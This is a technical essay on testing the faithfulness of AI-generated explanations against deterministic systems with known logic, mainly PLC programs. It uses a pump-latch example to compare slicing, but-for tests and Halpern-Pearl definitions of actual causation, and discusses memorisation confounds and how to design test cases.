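# Using systems with known causal logic to test whether AI explanations are faithful

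## What the test measures and why known logic helps

An explanation of a machine's output is faithful if it describes what actually caused that output. Language models can now write fluent explanations of almost any system, from a credit-scoring model to a factory controller, and of their own answers. But fluency is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true, and a reader may have no way to discover that a convincing explanation is wrong, because for most AI systems nobody can compute the right one.

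One way around this is to have the language model explain a much simpler machine, such as a deterministic controller, which always gives the same outputs for the same inputs in the same order. An experimenter who has the controller's whole program can compute the true causes of each output and mark the explanation against them. The *explained system* is the system whose behaviour the model explains, here the controller. The *explainer* is the language model that writes the explanation. The *reference answer* is the correct explanation, computed from the program.

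False explanations can have legal consequences. In the United States, a creditor that rejects a loan application must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons, and lenders have begun to use machine learning models that are hard to inspect. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, interpret the regulations and the purpose of the underlying law as requiring the stated reasons to match the actual basis of the model's decision.

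### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, natural language autoencoders, a recent technique for describing a model's internal activity in words, might describe a model as deciding to soften bad news. That description is easy to believe, but it could still be unfaithful, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out.

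Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and believes it reflects how the model reached the prediction. An implausible explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious.

Asking people to rate explanations does not test faithfulness. Raters who do not know how the model works can only judge plausibility, or whether the explanation seems right to them. Measuring whether explanations help people with a task does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users do better with the highlights than without them because sensible-looking highlights accompany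 correct outputs, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model made its decisions.

Faithfulness also differs from being right about the world. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, built a monitoring system in which conventional detectors decide whether an abnormal industrial sensor reading came from a change in the process, a failed instrument, or corruption of the value in transit. A language model then puts the decision into words. The detectors were wrong in 26 of 260 simulated incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents gave the cause the detectors had chosen. Those explanations were faithful because they correctly reported the detectors' decision, even though it was wrong about the plant. An explanation that named the actual cause would have been unfaithful.

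Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation loses information because it simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that for any explanation method, somebody will eventually find an input where the explanation differs from the model's reasoning. They ask for graded scores instead of a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. Explanations of a small controller are easier to judge, since a narrow question about one output often has a short and exact answer.

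### Explaining another system and explaining oneself

Klymenko's language models explained decisions that other software had made. In a *self-explanation*, a model explains its own output. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024), the term includes chain-of-thought reasoning (the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer), lists of the input words that mattered most, and statements about how the answer would change if the input changed.

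Explaining a controller and explaining a model's own answer draw on different information, although the resulting texts may look alike. An explainer that receives a controller's program, its starting state and a record of its inputs has everything that determined the output and only needs to reason carefully. A model that explains itself would need some access to the computation behind its answer. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that models have no such access, because producing the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a test that does not depend on inner access, counting a self-explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. On either view, a good score at explaining controllers is not yet evidence about self-explanation.

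Explaining another system is not always easy either. When Klymenko withheld the detectors' verdict and asked four language models to find the cause from the same evidence, the models were right in 47 to 59% of incidents, against 90% for the detectors. These were small open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, well behind the leading models of 2026, so the figures don't show what the best models can do. Given the verdict, the same models wrote explanations that passed mechanical checks in all but 4 of 1,300 cases. The checks included whether the stated cause matched the verdict and whether each number appeared in the facts supplied. A model can therefore write explanations that pass such checks even if it often fails to find the cause itself.

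### Why the true explanation is usually missing

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. It notes that the field lacks true explanations to compare with, because these would require knowledge of a model's internal reasoning. For example, a heatmap is an explanation meant to mark the regions of an image that mattered to a model. If it highlights an odd region, the heatmap alone can't show whether the model relied on the wrong part of the image or the model is sound and the explanation method is at fault.

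Researchers therefore fall back on proxies, which rest on different assumptions (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). They can also contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues showed that any two of three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

Two of those measures apply to explanations that pick out some inputs as the important ones. An explanation does well on *sufficiency* if the output stays the same when only those inputs are kept. It does well on *comprehensiveness* if the output changes when they are removed. Suppose an alarm sounds if A and B are both on, or if C and D are both on, and all four are on. The explanation "A and B" does perfectly on sufficiency, since A and B alone would sound the alarm, but fails on comprehensiveness, since C and D would sound it without them. The explanation "A and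 C" fails on sufficiency, since A and C alone would not sound the alarm, but does perfectly on comprehensiveness, since removing them breaks both pairs.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves choices open, and that whoever evaluates an explanation has to justify those choices. This is still true when the program's logic is known. For example, the experimenter has to decide whether a question is about what was sufficient to produce the output or what was necessary for it. Once the experimenter has decided, they can work out the answer from the program.

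A reference answer computed from the program reflects what the controller did, bugs included. It therefore avoids the problem Jacovi and Goldberg raise with marking explanations against answers that people supply, which is that labels shaped by what people think a model *should* do reward plausible explanations. They also remark that interpretation would be unnecessary if people understood the model. That may well be true of the controller, but the test uses the controller to expose the explainer's mistakes, and it helps that somebody already understands it. The comparison can also refute an explanation, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* requires of any such check.

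### Programmable logic controllers

Industrial plants have many suitable machines. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the basic arrangement, called a control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller works out a response, and an actuator such as a valve, switch or motor acts on the process. A *programmable logic controller*, or PLC, is an industrial computer that serves as the controller. PLCs are used in nuclear power stations, water treatment plants, refineries and railway signalling.

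A PLC works in a repeated cycle, and each pass is called a *scan*. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes the steps. The PLC first copies all its inputs into memory at once. It then runs the program from top to bottom using only that copy, so a sensor change during this step has no effect until the next scan. Finally, it sends the results to the actuators, does some housekeeping and starts again. A scan typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds. An *input/output trace* is a table of every input and output value, with one row per scan. *Trace2ST* (2026) uses the term in work on recovering PLC programs from such tables.

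Some values carry over from one scan to the next. The simplest case is a *latch*, a variable that a brief signal switches on and that stays on until another signal switches it off. Many machines use a latch to keep running after the operator releases the start button. Timers and counters also store values between scans, so the current inputs alone do not determine the output. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), which evaluates PLC programs written by language models, notes that a test of behaviour has to fix the sequence of inputs, the starting state, the passage of time and which scans are observed. The order of statements also matters, because a later line can use a value that an earlier line computed.

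An experimenter can have a system's program and still not know exactly what it does. According to *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), the international standard for PLC languages, IEC 61131-3, does not define how a scan reads inputs and writes outputs, so the experimenter needs to state the convention used. Software that analyses programs can also misinterpret them. *K-ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives an executable definition of one PLC language and uses it to check an automated verifier. The verifier's translation of a stairwell lighting program had dropped a timer, so it passed the controller as safe even though the light stayed on while the corridor was empty. A reference answer from that verifier could have been wrong for the same reason.

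### The pump program

The running example is a controller for a pump that fills a tank. Its program has two lines:

```
Run  := (Start OR Run) AND NOT Stop AND NOT Trip
Pump := Run AND NOT High
```

The sign := gives the variable on the left the value of the expression on the right. Start and Stop are push buttons, Trip is a protective signal such as a motor overload, and High is a sensor that is true while the tank is full. Run is a latch, and it is false at first. On the right-hand side of the first line, Run still has its value from the previous scan. The second line uses the new value. Here is a trace of five scans, with the stored variable Run included:

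| Scan | Start | Stop | Trip | High | Run | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false | false | true | on |
| 2 | false | false | false | false | true | on |
| 3 | false | false | true | false | false | off |
| 4 | false | false | false | true | false | off |
| 5 | false | false | false | false | false | off |

The pump is off at scan 5 because Run is false. Run is false because Trip cleared the latch at scan 3 and nobody has pressed Start since. "The tank is full" would be a plausible explanation, since such a pump ought to stop when the tank is full, the program contains that rule, and High was true one scan earlier. That explanation is false because High is false at scan 5 and nothing in the program stores its earlier value.

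A *causal model* makes it possible to check this by calculation. It consists of a set of variables and, for each variable that depends on others, a rule that gives its value from theirs. Here the program supplies the rules, and each variable counts once per scan, so that Run at scan 2 and Run at scan 3 are different variables. An *intervention* sets one variable to a chosen value and recomputes everything that depends on it. Everything else stays as it was. Two interventions on the pump give these results:

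| Pump at scan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | on | on | off | off | off |
| High set to false at scan 4 | on | on | off | off | off |
| Trip set to false at scan 3 | on | on | on | off | on |

Removing the full tank changes nothing at any scan, but removing the trip leaves the pump running at scan 5. Without the trip, the full tank stops the pump at scan 4, but the pump restarts on its own as soon as High is false again, whereas a trip keeps it off until somebody presses Start. The recorded trace alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart, because the pump was off in the only scan where High was true. The cause at scan 4 is harder to identify because a false Run and a true High were each enough to keep the pump off, so changing either one alone leaves it off.

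Researchers apply the same idea to systems far more complicated than a pump. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines a language model's faithfulness as the agreement between each concept's actual effect on the model's answers and the effect its explanations imply. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), the explanations describe a separate model. An evaluator uses the explanation to predict what that model would do in an edited situation, and the score depends on whether the prediction is correct.

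### Earlier checks against white-box models

Researchers have tested explanation methods on models with known workings for at least ten years. Such a model is called a *white box*, in contrast to a black box, which shows only its inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. To check it, they trained two kinds of readable classifier on product reviews, sparse logistic regression (a weighted sum over a few words) and decision trees. Both used at most 10 features for any one review, so the researchers knew which features mattered and could measure what share of them each explanation recovered.

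LIME recovered more than 90% on both kinds of model. A rival method, which removed the most influential features one by one until the prediction changed, did substantially worse on the decision trees, because changing a single feature in a tree often has no effect on the prediction. Scan 4 in the pump program presents the same difficulty.

Later studies extended the approach to models, some of them neural networks, whose output is a sum of separate contributions. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) counts a model as a white box if software can extract the exact contribution of each feature, even if a person could not read the model. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) also uses the model's own contributions as the ground truth. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) tests the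 faithfulness measures themselves. It uses a decision tree as both the model and the explanation, so the correct score is perfect. Its experiments also show that estimated scores come out low when there is too little data for the number of possible explanations.

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists a dozen white-box studies in its online catalogue of evaluation methods. Researchers first proposed the check for explanations that assign a score to each input feature. The catalogue's entry suggests that the check could also work for natural-language explanations, but describes automating the comparison as a challenge. Software can compare two lists of features directly, but a sentence such as "it tripped and nobody restarted it" must first be translated into claims about variables. A controller's state can also depend on earlier events. A linear model or a decision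 tree computes each prediction from its current input, while the pump's state at scan 5 depends on an event two scans earlier.

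## Choosing a controller and writing cases that memory cannot answer

The pump program has two lines, and a reader can work out its answers by hand. A real test needs a system that somebody might want explained, and hundreds of questions about it whose answers software can compute. A language model must not be able to answer those questions from what it already knows about pumps.

### Candidate systems

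Logic circuits are the simplest candidates. Their gates compute AND, OR and NOT, and if a circuit has no storage elements, its outputs depend only on its current inputs. The pump program's second line is such a circuit, with Run and High as inputs. Plants use this kind of logic for interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing interlocks as a cause-and-effect matrix, a table that represents a set of Boolean expressions. But a circuit without storage elements can't be used to test whether an explainer can trace an output back to an earlier event, as the question about scan 5 required.

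PLC programs add that memory through latches, timers and counters. People also already use AI to work on them. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial assistants, including the Siemens Industrial Copilot, that write and explain control logic in a chat window.

A behaviour tree is a common way to control robots and computer game characters. As *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes, a signal called a tick enters at the root at regular intervals and passes down to the leaves, which either check a condition or perform an action. Each leaf returns Success, Failure or Running. A sequence node runs its children from left to right and stops at the first one that does not succeed, while a fallback node stops at the first one that does not fail. Actions change variables that later nodes read, so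 a condition that failed in one branch may cause a robot's decision in another.

Fuzzy-rule controllers work with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. *ReForge* (2026) uses one to choose between algorithms for streaming video. The controller scores each rule by multiplying the degrees of truth of its conditions. In a worked example, a rule for the algorithm RobustMPC scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and a rule for the algorithm PaMoE scores 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the controller chooses RobustMPC. Every choice can be traced to the highest-scoring rule or to an override. Other fuzzy systems, such as the one in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026), take a weighted average of all their rules, so several rules jointly determine the output. XCF's fuzzy rules approximate another controller, so an explanation could match the rules perfectly and still be wrong about that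 controller.

A *Markov decision process* consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. A policy is whatever chooses the actions. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) used a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state, to compute the exact chance of reaching a goal from each state. These reference answers describe the environment and the best action in it, but they don't explain why a policy chose an action, and the policy is often a neural network. If the experimenter replaces the network with a table of actions, the policy is fully known, but the only reason for any action is that the table lists it.

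| System | What the experimenter knows exactly | Memory | What makes answers costly | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic circuit | Every gate | None without storage elements | Each extra input doubles the cases | Interlocks |
| PLC program | Every statement, under a stated scan convention | Latches, timers, counters | Numeric variables, long traces | Factories, power and water plants |
| Behaviour tree | The tree, and the leaves if their code is available | Variables that actions change | Joint changes to several variables | Robots, games |
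| Fuzzy rules | Every rule and every degree of truth | None in the rules themselves | Many overlapping rules | Control, video streaming |
| Markov decision process | Every transition probability | The current state | Number of states | Mostly puzzles and small models of real tasks |

Small PLC programs are the best main choice for questions about causes. They have memory, questions about them have exact answers, and engineers already ask language models to explain them. Circuits are a useful comparison. If an explainer does well on circuits but badly on PLC programs with about as many operators, it probably has trouble tracking stored values.

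### How large the system can grow

The time needed to compute a reference answer depends on the question. Computing the effect of a single intervention, such as removing the pump's trip, takes almost no time even for a long program. Searching for every combination of changes that would have made a difference is harder. The pump's trace contains 20 input values (four inputs over five scans), which allow 20 single changes but more than a million combinations. Love and colleagues kept such searches short on random behaviour trees with up to 12 variables and 8 leaves, where no question required more than 88 trial changes and the slowest answer took 0.37 seconds.

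Questions about every possible run take even more work to answer. "Can the pump ever run while Trip is true?" requires a proof that covers all input sequences. Numbers make such proofs difficult, because a single 16-bit counter has 65,536 possible values and two of them have over four billion combinations. Dantas and colleagues report that an older prover failed to finish within 120 seconds on some programs with timers, while their own tool succeeded by reasoning about all of a counter's values in one query. *PLCverif* (2022) reports that a verification tool maintained by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could not yet handle some large PLC projects whole. Engineers worked around this by splitting a project into parts, but nobody had found a general way to combine the results.

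Koziolek and colleagues note that real control software can contain hundreds of thousands of function blocks. A test with exact answers to every kind of question will therefore use programs far smaller than those in a refinery. Single what-if questions about a recorded run can be used with much larger programs, so an experimenter who wants to know how faithful explanations are at that scale should use those questions.

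### What "fully known logic" leaves out

A PLC program is only part of a control loop. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, run PLC programs against a simulated plant and describe each cycle with three equations. Without the terms for outside conditions and scan length, they are:

```
(C', Y) = Exec(C, X)
P' = F(P, Y)
X' = H(P')
```

X stands for the inputs, Y for the outputs, C for the program's stored variables and P for the physical state of the plant. A prime marks the next value. The program determines only Exec. The plant's physics determines F, and the sensors determine H.

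Removing the trip at scan 3 leaves the pump running at scan 5 only if the inputs stay as recorded. In a real tank, the extra pumping at scan 3 would have added water, and High might still have been true at scan 5. The experimenter can avoid this problem by asking what the program would have done with the same inputs, and should state that condition in the question to the explainer. The reference answer should mention the High signal and not the water, because the program has no information about whether the sensor is accurate.

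Leaving out the plant can also hide why a machine failed. Kim and colleagues give the example of a program that closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises a lift. The commands come in the right order, but if the gripper closes slowly, the lift rises without the workpiece. An explanation based on the program alone would be correct about why the lift rose but would omit the slow gripper.

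Timing also causes problems. A button press that begins and ends between two readings of the inputs never reaches the program, and a program with timers can behave differently when its scans take longer.

Finally, the hardware's maker may hide part of the logic. Siemens programming software includes functions whose code the user cannot see. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had to reconstruct several of them to verify a safety system for a particle accelerator in Germany. To reconstruct FDBACK, a function that raises an error if a device fails to respond in time, they read its documentation, ran it in a simulator with different inputs, wrote their own version and compared that version with the simulated results. Their version took about 100 lines of code, and they checked it only on the scenarios they had simulated.

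Even visible code can run differently on different equipment. In *K-ST*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote an executable definition of Structured Text, the PLC language that the pump program resembles. They checked it by running 567 programs from GitHub and comparing the results with commercial compilers. They also used it to find five bugs and nine functional defects in the compiler of OpenPLC, an open-source platform. For a test of explanations, the simplest precaution is to leave out hidden functions and name the software that defines how the program runs.

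A behaviour tree's structure is always known, but someone must also declare which variables each leaf reads and writes. Love and colleagues show that if the declaration omits a variable that an action changes, their search cannot find explanations that pass through that action.

### Passing without following the logic

An explainer that has seen a program before may answer questions about it correctly without working through it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, notes that models can memorise details from code repositories and that memorisation often looks like reasoning. The first line of the pump program is the standard start-stop latch from introductory PLC courses. A model that recognises it can explain why the pump keeps running after the operator releases Start without tracing the line's logic.

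A model can also infer answers from names. The names Stop, Trip and High are almost enough to work out how the pump behaves. Industrial tag names contain similar information. For example, the LT in LT-104 stands for level transmitter.

A model can also guess correctly from the general habits of the field. Koziolek and colleagues cite an estimate that about a dozen standard strategies cover more than 95% of typical process control cases, so a model that always describes the usual strategy will usually be right. It will be wrong when the program does something unusual, which is when somebody needs an explanation. In *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of error in older models such as GPT-4o, whose prior beliefs about the best behaviour limited their understanding of what an agent did.

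High scores on famous problems are therefore somewhat suspect. In Gross and Spieker's tests, the model Qwen3.5 averaged 0.99 out of 1 on the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, but 0.59 on a job-scheduling task. Memory may explain part of the gap, but the scheduling task also involves chance, so it may simply be harder.

*Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of memory directly. The researchers trained agents on two well-known simulated tasks and collected their failures: 47 from Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid with holes in it, and 44 from Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 explained each failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a long prompt that included the task's documentation, which gave 546 explanations. The models wrote another 132 explanations for a disguised version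 of Lunar Lander, with its name removed and the order of the numbers that describe the spacecraft's state reversed.

GPT-5 then graded all the explanations on six measures, including correctness, which it judged against a human-written explanation. Overall quality stayed the same or rose slightly under the disguise. Correctness rose for DeepSeek-R1 but fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2, even as their explanations became more concise and scored higher for helpfulness.

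Suntharamoorthy and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drawing on memorised knowledge of Lunar Lander and DeepSeek-R1 relying more on the data in the prompt. The evidence is suggestive at best. The differences were modest, and the researchers acknowledge that disguising the task may not have fully suppressed prior knowledge. GPT-5 also graded its own explanations as well as the other models', and only one person checked the grades. A more serious problem is that the short prompt said little about how the simulator works, so removing the name took away useful information about the task. A model could do worse without the name even if it reasoned carefully from the information that remained.

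A PLC test can avoid this last problem because the prompt includes the program itself, so the explainer still has all the rules after every name has changed.

### Writing cases that require the program

The easiest countermeasure is to replace meaningful names with neutral ones:

```
M := (A OR M) AND NOT B AND NOT C
Y := M AND NOT D
```

The reference answers stay the same apart from the names. A model may still recognise the structure of a latch, so it helps to rewrite expressions in equivalent forms, such as changing `NOT B AND NOT C` to `NOT (B OR C)`.

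Another approach keeps the familiar names and changes the logic so that it contradicts custom. Suppose the prompt describes a pump that fills a tank, but the second line reads:

```
Pump := Run AND High
```

This pump runs only when the tank is already full. At scan 2 of the original trace, Run is true and High is false, so the pump is off because the tank is not full. The names don't suggest this rule, so an explainer that relies on how pumps usually work would find no reason for the pump to be off and may invent one, such as the operator having released Start.

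An experimenter can learn more by combining contrary logic with neutral names, which remove the expectations that the logic contradicts. If an explainer fails on the strange pump with its familiar names but succeeds on the same program with neutral names, its expectations about pumps misled it. If it fails on both, it probably cannot follow the logic. Success on the ordinary pump with familiar names is weak evidence either way. The experimenter can find out how weak by asking the same questions without the program in the prompt and counting how many the explainer still gets right.

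Generating new programs avoids the problem of memorised ones. Love and colleagues built random behaviour trees by adding nodes until the tree had the desired number of leaves, then choosing at random whether each inner node was a sequence or a fallback and which variables each leaf used. Random generation produces many uninformative cases. When they flipped one starting variable in each of 1,800 runs, the tree behaved exactly as before in 1,113 of them. An experimenter has to screen out most of these cases but should keep some, because an explainer also needs to recognise when a change made no difference.

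Random programs do not look much like real ones. As a compromise, Kim and colleagues based *PLCWorld* on recurring relations, such as waiting for a sensor before moving, that they identified in 2,201 industrial project files and related documents. They then built new tasks around these relations with different goals, equipment layouts and numbers. The same method would work for explanation questions.

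Matched pairs are the most precise tool. Two programs differ in a single operator, and the explainer answers the same question about both:

```
Pump := Run AND NOT High
Pump := Run OR NOT High
```

At scan 4, Run is false and High is true, so the pump is off under either program, but the explanations should differ. Setting High to false would have started the pump with OR but not with AND, which also requires Run to be true. The names, inputs and output are the same, so an explainer that gives the same account of High's role in both programs must be wrong about one of them. Counting a pair as correct only if both answers are right removes most of the credit for guessing from context.

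### Where the reference answers come from

None of these precautions helps if the reference answers contain the same mistake as the explanations. *PLCWorld* includes an example. The benchmark tests whether language models can write working PLC programs, and it does not ask for explanations. It has 100 tasks, most of which Kim and colleagues ran under several conditions, such as different starting positions or slower equipment, giving 473 task-condition pairs. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of cases on easy tasks and 25% on hard ones, which involve several jobs sharing equipment.

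One program came from Agents4PLC, a workflow in which GPT-5.5 writes both a program and the properties that a verifier then checks it against. The task was to release a workpiece from a gripper onto a receiver. An input called X22 becomes true when the receiver has received the workpiece, but GPT-5.5 misread it as meaning that the receiver was ready. The program therefore required X22 to be true before opening the gripper. The properties contained the same mistake, so the program passed verification. In the simulated plant, X22 could only become true after the gripper had opened, so the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under each of the three conditions.

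The verifier correctly established that the program satisfied the properties, but the program and the properties had a common source. Kim and colleagues present the case as an example of how a failure can happen and don't estimate how often it does. Agreement between program and properties still had some value, since the 11 programs whose properties Agents4PLC verified later succeeded in 37 of 40 cases.

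Anyone testing explanations can make the same mistake. If a language model writes the reference answers, or summarises the program for the person who writes them, an explainer that misreads the program in the same way will be marked correct. Reference answers should come from running or analysing the program, and the meaning of each signal should come from a specification that the explainer had no part in writing. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues followed a similar rule for the accelerator's safety system by having separate teams write the requirements, develop the program and verify it.

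A second tool that computes the answers independently can catch errors in the first. When the two disagree, the experimenter has to examine both. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022) makes the same point about verification, where a mismatch can mean a bug in the program or an error in the specification. *PLCWorld*'s simulator and an independent compiler produced matching traces in 5,552 of 5,570 comparisons, and the verdicts on success and safety agreed in every comparison.

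The marking also needs testing. Kim and colleagues gave their evaluator 72 alternative programs that solved the tasks in different ways, and it accepted them all. They also gave it 542 programs with deliberate faults, and each one triggered the rule it was meant to break. Four practitioners reviewed the task descriptions, which led to changes in 18 of them. Designers of an explanation test could check their marking in a similar way before testing any language model, using correct explanations in unusual wording and fluent explanations with one false cause.

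## Working out the true causes of an output

The pump was off at scan 5 because it had tripped and nobody had restarted it. To turn that judgement into a reference answer, an experimenter needs a procedure that software can apply to any program and its trace. Several such procedures exist, and they differ in how much they exclude from the causes.

### Slices

A *slice* is the part of a program that can affect a chosen variable. Software computes a static slice from the program text alone. It starts with the chosen variable, collects the variables read by the line that sets it, then does the same for each of those variables until it finds nothing new. For Pump, the second line adds Run and High, and the first line adds Start, Stop and Trip. The slice is the whole program, so it can't refute "the tank is full" as an explanation at scan 5.

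Static slices are more useful in larger programs, where many variables don't affect a given output. An explanation that attributes the output to a variable outside the slice is wrong whatever the trace contains.

A dynamic slice also uses the recorded run. It treats each variable at each scan as a separate item and follows only the links that lead to the output. Pump at scan 5 depends on Run and High at scan 5, Run at scan 5 depends on Run at scan 4, and so on back to the start. The slice contains 16 of the 20 recorded input values: Start, Stop and Trip at all five scans, and High only at scan 5. High at scan 4 is not among them, which already refutes the story about the full tank. But the slice still includes the Stop button at every scan, although nobody pressed it.

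The recorded values can narrow the slice further. Only the false parts of a false AND expression account for its result, while all parts of a false OR expression do. At scan 5, Run is false and NOT High is true, so only Run matters. Run is false because Start at scan 5 and the stored value from scan 4 are both false. The same reasoning traces the scan 4 value to Start at scan 4 and the stored value from scan 3. At scan 3 the pump had been running, and Trip alone made the line false, so the search ends there. The remaining input values are Trip at scan 3, Start at scan 4 and Start at scan 5.

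*Oeritte* (Ovsiannikova, Buzhinsky and colleagues, 2021) uses rules of this kind to explain function block diagrams, in which engineers draw control logic as connected boxes. It defines a cause as a set of values that together produce the output under the program's rules, with every value in the set needed. If an output has several such sets, the tool shows all of them together. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of variables times the number of time steps, so the method can handle much larger programs than the pump's.

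### Changing one input at a time

A *but-for cause* is a fact whose change alone would have changed the outcome. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes this as the standard test in law. Applying it to the pump at scan 5 takes 20 reruns of the program, each with one recorded input value flipped and the rest left alone. Only three of them turn the pump on:

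| Change | Run at scan 3 | Run at scan 4 | Run at scan 5 | Pump at scan 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip at scan 3 set to false | true | true | true | on |
| Start at scan 4 set to true | false | true | true | on |
| Start at scan 5 set to true | false | false | true | on |
| Any of the other 17 changes | false | false | false | off |

The narrowed slice contained these same three values. Start at scan 3 is not on the list because a trip overrides Start in the same scan, so an explanation that cites the operator's failure to press Start in that scan is wrong.

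Two of the three causes are things that did not happen. Most people asked about the pump would mention the trip first and might not call an unpressed button a cause. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) deals with mismatches between formal definitions and intuition by adding a theory of defaults, or what normally happens. In the version that his 2015 paper describes, an imagined run counts only if it is at least as normal as the real one. If the experimenter declares that each of the pump's inputs is normally false, removing the trip makes the run more normal and pressing Start makes it less normal, so the trip becomes the only cause. But the program contains no information about what is normal, so the experimenter has to supply it, and somebody else might reasonably disagree.

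### When two causes are each enough

At scan 4, a false Run and a true High were each enough to keep the pump off, so flipping any one of the 20 input values doesn't turn it on. The but-for test therefore implies that no input caused the pump to be off, which can't be right.

Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Halpern's example is a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough. To find the answer for the pump, the experimenter has to change inputs in pairs. Of the 190 possible pairs, two turn the pump on at scan 4:

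- High at scan 4 set to false and Trip at scan 3 set to false
- High at scan 4 set to false and Start at scan 4 set to true

Every larger combination that works contains one of these pairs.

Theories of *actual causation* try to define which facts count as causes of a particular event in such cases. Halpern's 2015 definition has three conditions. First, the candidate facts and the outcome must both have occurred. Second, changing the candidate facts, possibly while holding some other variables at their actual values, must prevent the outcome. Third, no smaller set of these facts may satisfy the first two conditions. At scan 4, no single input value meets the second condition, so the causes are the two pairs. Halpern calls each member of a pair part of a cause.

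Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more permissive definition in 2005. It lets the experimenter test a fact while giving other variables values they did not have. To avoid counting too many facts as causes, it also requires that the outcome still occur when the fact has its real value, even if only some of those other changes are made. If the trip had never happened, the full tank would have decided whether the pump ran, so High at scan 4 is a cause by itself. If the tank had not been full, the trip would have decided it, and so would a press of Start. The 2005 definition therefore gives three separate causes where the 2015 definition gives two pairs.

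The difference between the 2005 and 2015 definitions affects how to mark an explanation. "The pump was off because the tank was full" names a cause under the 2005 definition but only part of one under the 2015 definition, so it deserves credit as true but incomplete. A complete answer would also mention either the trip or the missing restart. The similar sentence "If the tank had not been full, the pump would have run" should be marked differently because it is false under any definition, as rerunning the program would show.

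The choice of definition also matters for matched pairs, such as the two programs that differ only in AND and OR. With `Pump := Run OR NOT High`, each of the three changes would have turned the pump on at scan 4 by itself. The 2005 definition lists High at scan 4, Trip at scan 3 and Start at scan 4 as causes for both programs, so an explainer could get full marks by giving the same list twice, without taking the operator into account. The but-for test and the 2015 definition each give different answers for the two programs. Halpern counts this as a possible advantage of the 2015 version, since it can distinguish causes that were each enough from causes that were all needed.

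The 2015 definition has a drawback of its own, which is that its answers can depend on how somebody wrote the program. Here is a longer version of the pump's second line that behaves identically for all inputs:

```
OnlyFull := Run AND High
OnlyStopped := NOT Run AND NOT High
Both := NOT Run AND High
Pump := NOT (OnlyFull OR OnlyStopped OR Both)
```

At scan 4, Both is true and the other two new variables are false. If the experimenter holds OnlyStopped at false and sets High to false, Both also becomes false and the pump turns on. High is now a cause on its own. Halpern discusses the same effect in the forest fire example and considers it desirable, since including such variables suggests an interest in how the outcome came about. But it is a nuisance in a test that rewrites programs to disguise them. The experimenter can avoid it by treating only the inputs as variables. Applying the definition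 then means searching for the smallest sets of input changes that alter the output, which always gives the same answer for equivalent programs.

That simplification loses information when one cause acts before another can. Halpern uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Suzy's throw breaks the bottle, though Billy's would have broken it otherwise. The pump case is similar if Trip is true at both scan 3 and scan 4. The first trip clears the latch, so the second has nothing left to clear. Yet removing only the first trip would not have kept the pump running, because the second would have stopped it. With only the inputs as variables, the two trips look interchangeable.

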